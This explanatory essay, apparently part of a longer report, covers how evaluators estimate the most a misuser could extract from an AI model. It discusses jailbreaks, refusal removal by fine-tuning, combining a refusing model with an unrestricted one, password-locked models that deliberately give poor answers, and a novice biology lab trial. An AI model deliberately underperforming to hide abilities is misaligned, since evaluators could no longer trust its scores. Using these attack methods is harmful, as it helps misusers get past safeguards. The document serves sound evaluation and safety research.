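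A poor removal method is the easiest failure to catch. An evaluator could have learned nothing about the original model's ability to hack from the version of Llama-3.1-8B that scored zero on programming after supervised fine-tuning. Counting the remaining refusals and testing the model on harmless tasks would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

Tools and scaffolds are easier to overlook. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists external tools and carefully written prompts among the ways to improve a model after training. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model doesn't reveal how much it would gain from tools or a scaffold. A customer with no access to the weights can build both, so they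 count towards the prompt-only ceiling. If an evaluator tests a helpful-only model without a browser, the score is at best an upper estimate of what attackers could do without one.

The number of attempts matters in the same way. Suppose a helpful-only model solves a hacking challenge in 30% of attempts and a jailbroken model solves it in 20%. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts with the jailbroken model has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the evaluator reported only the helpful-only model's single-attempt rate of 30%, the attacker's chance of success would be far higher than the reported figure, even without a better method. The helpful-only model would have a 97% chance over ten attempts.

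Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can tell which one worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden string confirms success. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no way to choose among them, and taking the most common answer did not improve gpt-oss's performance on biology questions.

Only people with a model's weights or access to a fine-tuning service can train it further on a dangerous subject. The score of a model trained merely to comply with requests does not limit what they could extract, which is why OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking. Even that result covers only attackers with no more than the skills and seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed.

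An attacker can also combine models, using a strong model that refuses dangerous requests for the parts of a project that look harmless and a weaker model without refusals for the rest. Testing each model alone doesn't measure what the pair can do. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap in ability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The trained model still fell well short of the frontier model, so the frontier model's helpful-only score holds as an upper limit, but the open model's own score before this training does not.

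Finally, people will invent new methods after the test. Greenblatt and colleagues note that new jailbreaks appear regularly. The company behind a hosted model can retest it and add protection when a new attack appears. Nobody can recall open weights, so a developer who publishes them needs an estimate that holds for as long as people keep using the model.

### Testing the methods on abilities known in advance

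Evaluators usually can't check how close a score is to the most a model can do, because they don't know that maximum. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The score with the password measures how much ability the model has. The researchers then tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning, without using the password.

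The experiments locked models with about 7 billion parameters, hiding their ability at programming, competition maths, explaining faults in code, and the MMLU exam. The weak behaviour mostly came from Pythia-1B, an old and small model. A locked model attempts the question and does badly rather than refusing, much like a model that gives deliberately poor answers to dangerous requests, so an evaluator who looked only at the compliance rate would see nothing wrong.

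Fine-tuning on good example answers usually recovered the hidden ability, and it took very few examples. On tasks that require a long answer, one example was often enough to recover most of the ability. The MMLU exam took a few hundred, possibly because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

Training also recovered abilities that the examples didn't cover. After training on one branch of maths, a model usually did as well as if it had trained on all of them, even when each branch had its own password. That is encouraging for evaluators who can't collect expert answers on the most dangerous topics. But training on a subject that wasn't used in the locking was not very effective, so harmless examples from an unrelated field may not recover a hidden ability.

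Fine-tuning failed or fell short in several situations. When the task was to explain faults in code, the models improved quickly but levelled off well below their score with the password. Training on the strong model's own answers almost fully restored their performance, so Greenblatt and colleagues think the models couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the answers wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their real ability, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used example answers from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because once a model outperforms every available expert, nobody can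 write examples as good as its best answers.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but it works only if the model occasionally produces a good answer. One method ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model wrote 640 answers and the researchers trained it on the best 64. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and explaining faults. It did worse on maths, because Pythia-1B was so bad at maths that a model imitating it rarely reached a correct solution. A model locked into producing random text never improved.

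The same limit applies to removing refusals with reinforcement learning. If a model complies but always answers dangerous questions poorly, training that rewards compliance won't bring out better answers.

Locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons, because the lock is a simple rule. With the password, the locked model usually imitates a separate strong model trained specifically for the task, which may also make the hidden ability easier to bring out. The researchers tested part of this concern on very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later, though the number was still small. The locked models also had no special protection against jailbreaks, so tests on them can't show how fine-tuning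 compares with prompts.

A later study, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), also used password-locked models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites it and the work of Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples is especially good at bringing out hidden abilities.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about hazardous biology from the training data. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and the stricter version of the filter discarded all of them, which came to 8.42% of the main training data. A milder version used a second program in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

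The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous biology, they scored at chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 documents related to biological threats, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Their scores still stayed well below the unfiltered model's. By comparison, Che and colleagues had undone most unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

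Removing refusals from a model like this would be pointless, since it would only replace them with wrong answers. The experiment also suggests a way to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or has knowledge that its answers don't show. If a little fine-tuning restores the score, the model probably already had the knowledge. If the score rises slowly over thousands of training steps, the model is probably learning the subject from the new text. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by plotting the score against the amount of training, but not from the final score alone.

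Filtering does not always have this effect. OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss's training data seems to have made little difference to its biology scores.

A low score is more trustworthy when the model lacks the knowledge than when it refuses, but a misuser could still get more out of the model than the score indicates. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking (the representation rerouting described earlier) stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and the passage.

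A search tool could therefore raise such a model's score a great deal. It is less clear how much this would help a misuser, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can search for the information could read it without the model.

The researchers also call their own attacks a lower bound on the worst case, and don't regard 10,000 steps as a lot. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. The models were also weak, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A much larger model may not be as hard to teach.

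### How a score can be too high

A score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, and one cause is the test itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also gave three models the answer options without the questions, and dropped every item that all three still got right. That removed nearly a third of the test, leaving 868 of the 1,273 questions.

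Fine-tuning can make a model better at this kind of guessing. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on biology documents that another model had rewritten to be false, hoping to suppress what little the filtered models knew. Their scores often went up. False documents can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models spot plausible options. An evaluator who saw the same rise after fine-tuning on genuine papers would probably have attributed it to recovered knowledge.

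Training material close to the test has a similar effect. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to find mistakes in laboratory protocols because early experiments had shown that it fell furthest short of experts at this task. Two of OpenAI's tests measure the same skill, so this training is the right way to estimate the highest score an attacker could get on them. But a model trained on a test's format can score higher without becoming much more useful in a laboratory. In this case the scores stayed below the experts' even after the training, which makes the finding of limited ability more convincing.

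Mistakes in a test can also inflate the score. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

The grader can also introduce error, particularly when the model was trained with a judge that rewards compliance, because such a model may confidently invent an answer. A misuser gains nothing from following an invented procedure, even if the grader gave it a high mark.

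Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may be good at correcting ordinary protocols but bad at the steps that make a weapon difficult to build, or it may have learned dangerous material from a source that the stand-in doesn't cover. U(A) is a ceiling on a test score, and inferring a limit on harm from it requires separate evidence about how test scores relate to what people manage to do.

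### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that relation in biology. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet with language models blocked, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had matched or beaten experts on biology tests.

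The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial found no sign that models helped, but it could easily have missed a benefit. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

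Other measures favour the language models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with models as without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

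Some of the gap between test scores and results came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Users probably contributed too. Biology test questions use an expert's vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

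If the users were part of the problem, the trial has the same weakness as a capability test with poor prompts. More skilled users might have got more out of the models, although participants who used them more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The models date from mid-2025, the participants had four hours of training in using them, and nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

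The models in the trial ran without outside filters but may still have refused some requests, so the trial can't show what helpful-only versions would have added. It does show that a model can score high on written questions and still make little or no difference to what beginners achieve. The gap between a model's score and what people can achieve with it may be much smaller in hacking, where an agent runs the commands itself and doesn't depend on a person's manual skill.

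### What a usable limit has to state

No test can support the claim that a model can't help with biological weapons. To make a claim they can defend, evaluators have to state which misusers it covers, how much those misusers can spend, when it was true, and how wrong it might be.

The attacker class needs more detail than "novice" or "expert". It should specify whether the attackers can only send prompts, can use a fine-tuning service or have the model's weights, and what tools, data and skill they have. The budget should cover the number of attempts as well as money and time. Readers need the date to know which methods and which other models were available.

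Part of the error margin comes from chance. If a model gets 35% on a test of 400 questions, chance could move the score by about five percentage points either way, or about nine if the test has 100 questions. A score of zero also needs a margin. A model with a 7% chance of solving each of 40 independent challenges would fail all of them about one time in 20, so a score of zero out of 40 doesn't rule out a success rate of 7%.

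The margin for imperfect elicitation is harder to set. A developer could estimate some of it by locking a harmless ability behind a password in a copy of the model and measuring how much of that ability the evaluation team recovers without the password. If the copy scores 80% with the password and the team reaches only 75% without it, the team's results on tests of dangerous capabilities may be too low by a similar amount. The developer could also keep one group of attackers separate from the evaluators and count how often the attackers do better. When Che and colleagues did this with the AI Security Institute's private attack, the attack beat fine-tuning on five of 65 models.

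A claim that combines these parts might read as follows, with invented details: "People who could only prompt this model, with a browser, a terminal and up to 50 attempts per task, would have scored no more than 45% on this test using the methods known in June 2026. The helpful-only version scored 35% under the same conditions. The 10-point margin allows five points for chance and five for elicitation that fell short." The claim could still be false, because no calculation can account for a method that nobody has thought of, but an outsider could check each part and identify any that were wrong.

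The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to limiting what a misuser could extract than most capability reports do. It specifies who the participants were, how much time they had, which models were involved and when the trial took place. Its pooled estimate has an upper limit of 2.62 times the success rate without language models. That limit depends on the statistical model used to calculate it, and it applies only to people like the participants.

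### What the EU asks for

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out expectations for elicitation. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

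Signatories to the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' practices with the Code. The methods must minimise the risk that the test brings out too little of the model's ability and the risk that the model deceives the evaluators. They must also match the abilities of potential misusers and how the company expects people to use the model.

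To meet that last requirement, an evaluator in effect has to specify a type of attacker, and companies can disagree about which type to assume. For their open-weight models, OpenAI assumed a skilled team with a large budget, while Meta assumed someone who couldn't fine-tune a model. These assumptions lead to different tests, and an evaluator following the Code would have to justify its choice.

The Code's examples of suitable measures cover most of what a budget should include: adjusting how much computing the model uses to answer, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Refusal removal fits under fine-tuning, but the Code is more explicit about it in its rules for outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients and the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures among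 the kinds of access companies may have to give these evaluators. A company can go without outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find any after a reasonable effort.

The "state of the art" standard also changes over time, so a method that met it in 2025 may fall short two years later. A 2025 framework document from METR, partly derived from the Code, calls for companies to run lighter or fuller evaluations at set points during development and deployment.

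To allow for error, signatories must define risk tiers with built-in safety margins, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These margins matter because a company can meet the elicitation standard by using the best known methods and still get a score that is only a lower bound on what a misuser could extract. Outsiders need both the score and the threshold to judge whether the margin is wide enough, and OpenAI published only the scores for gpt-oss.
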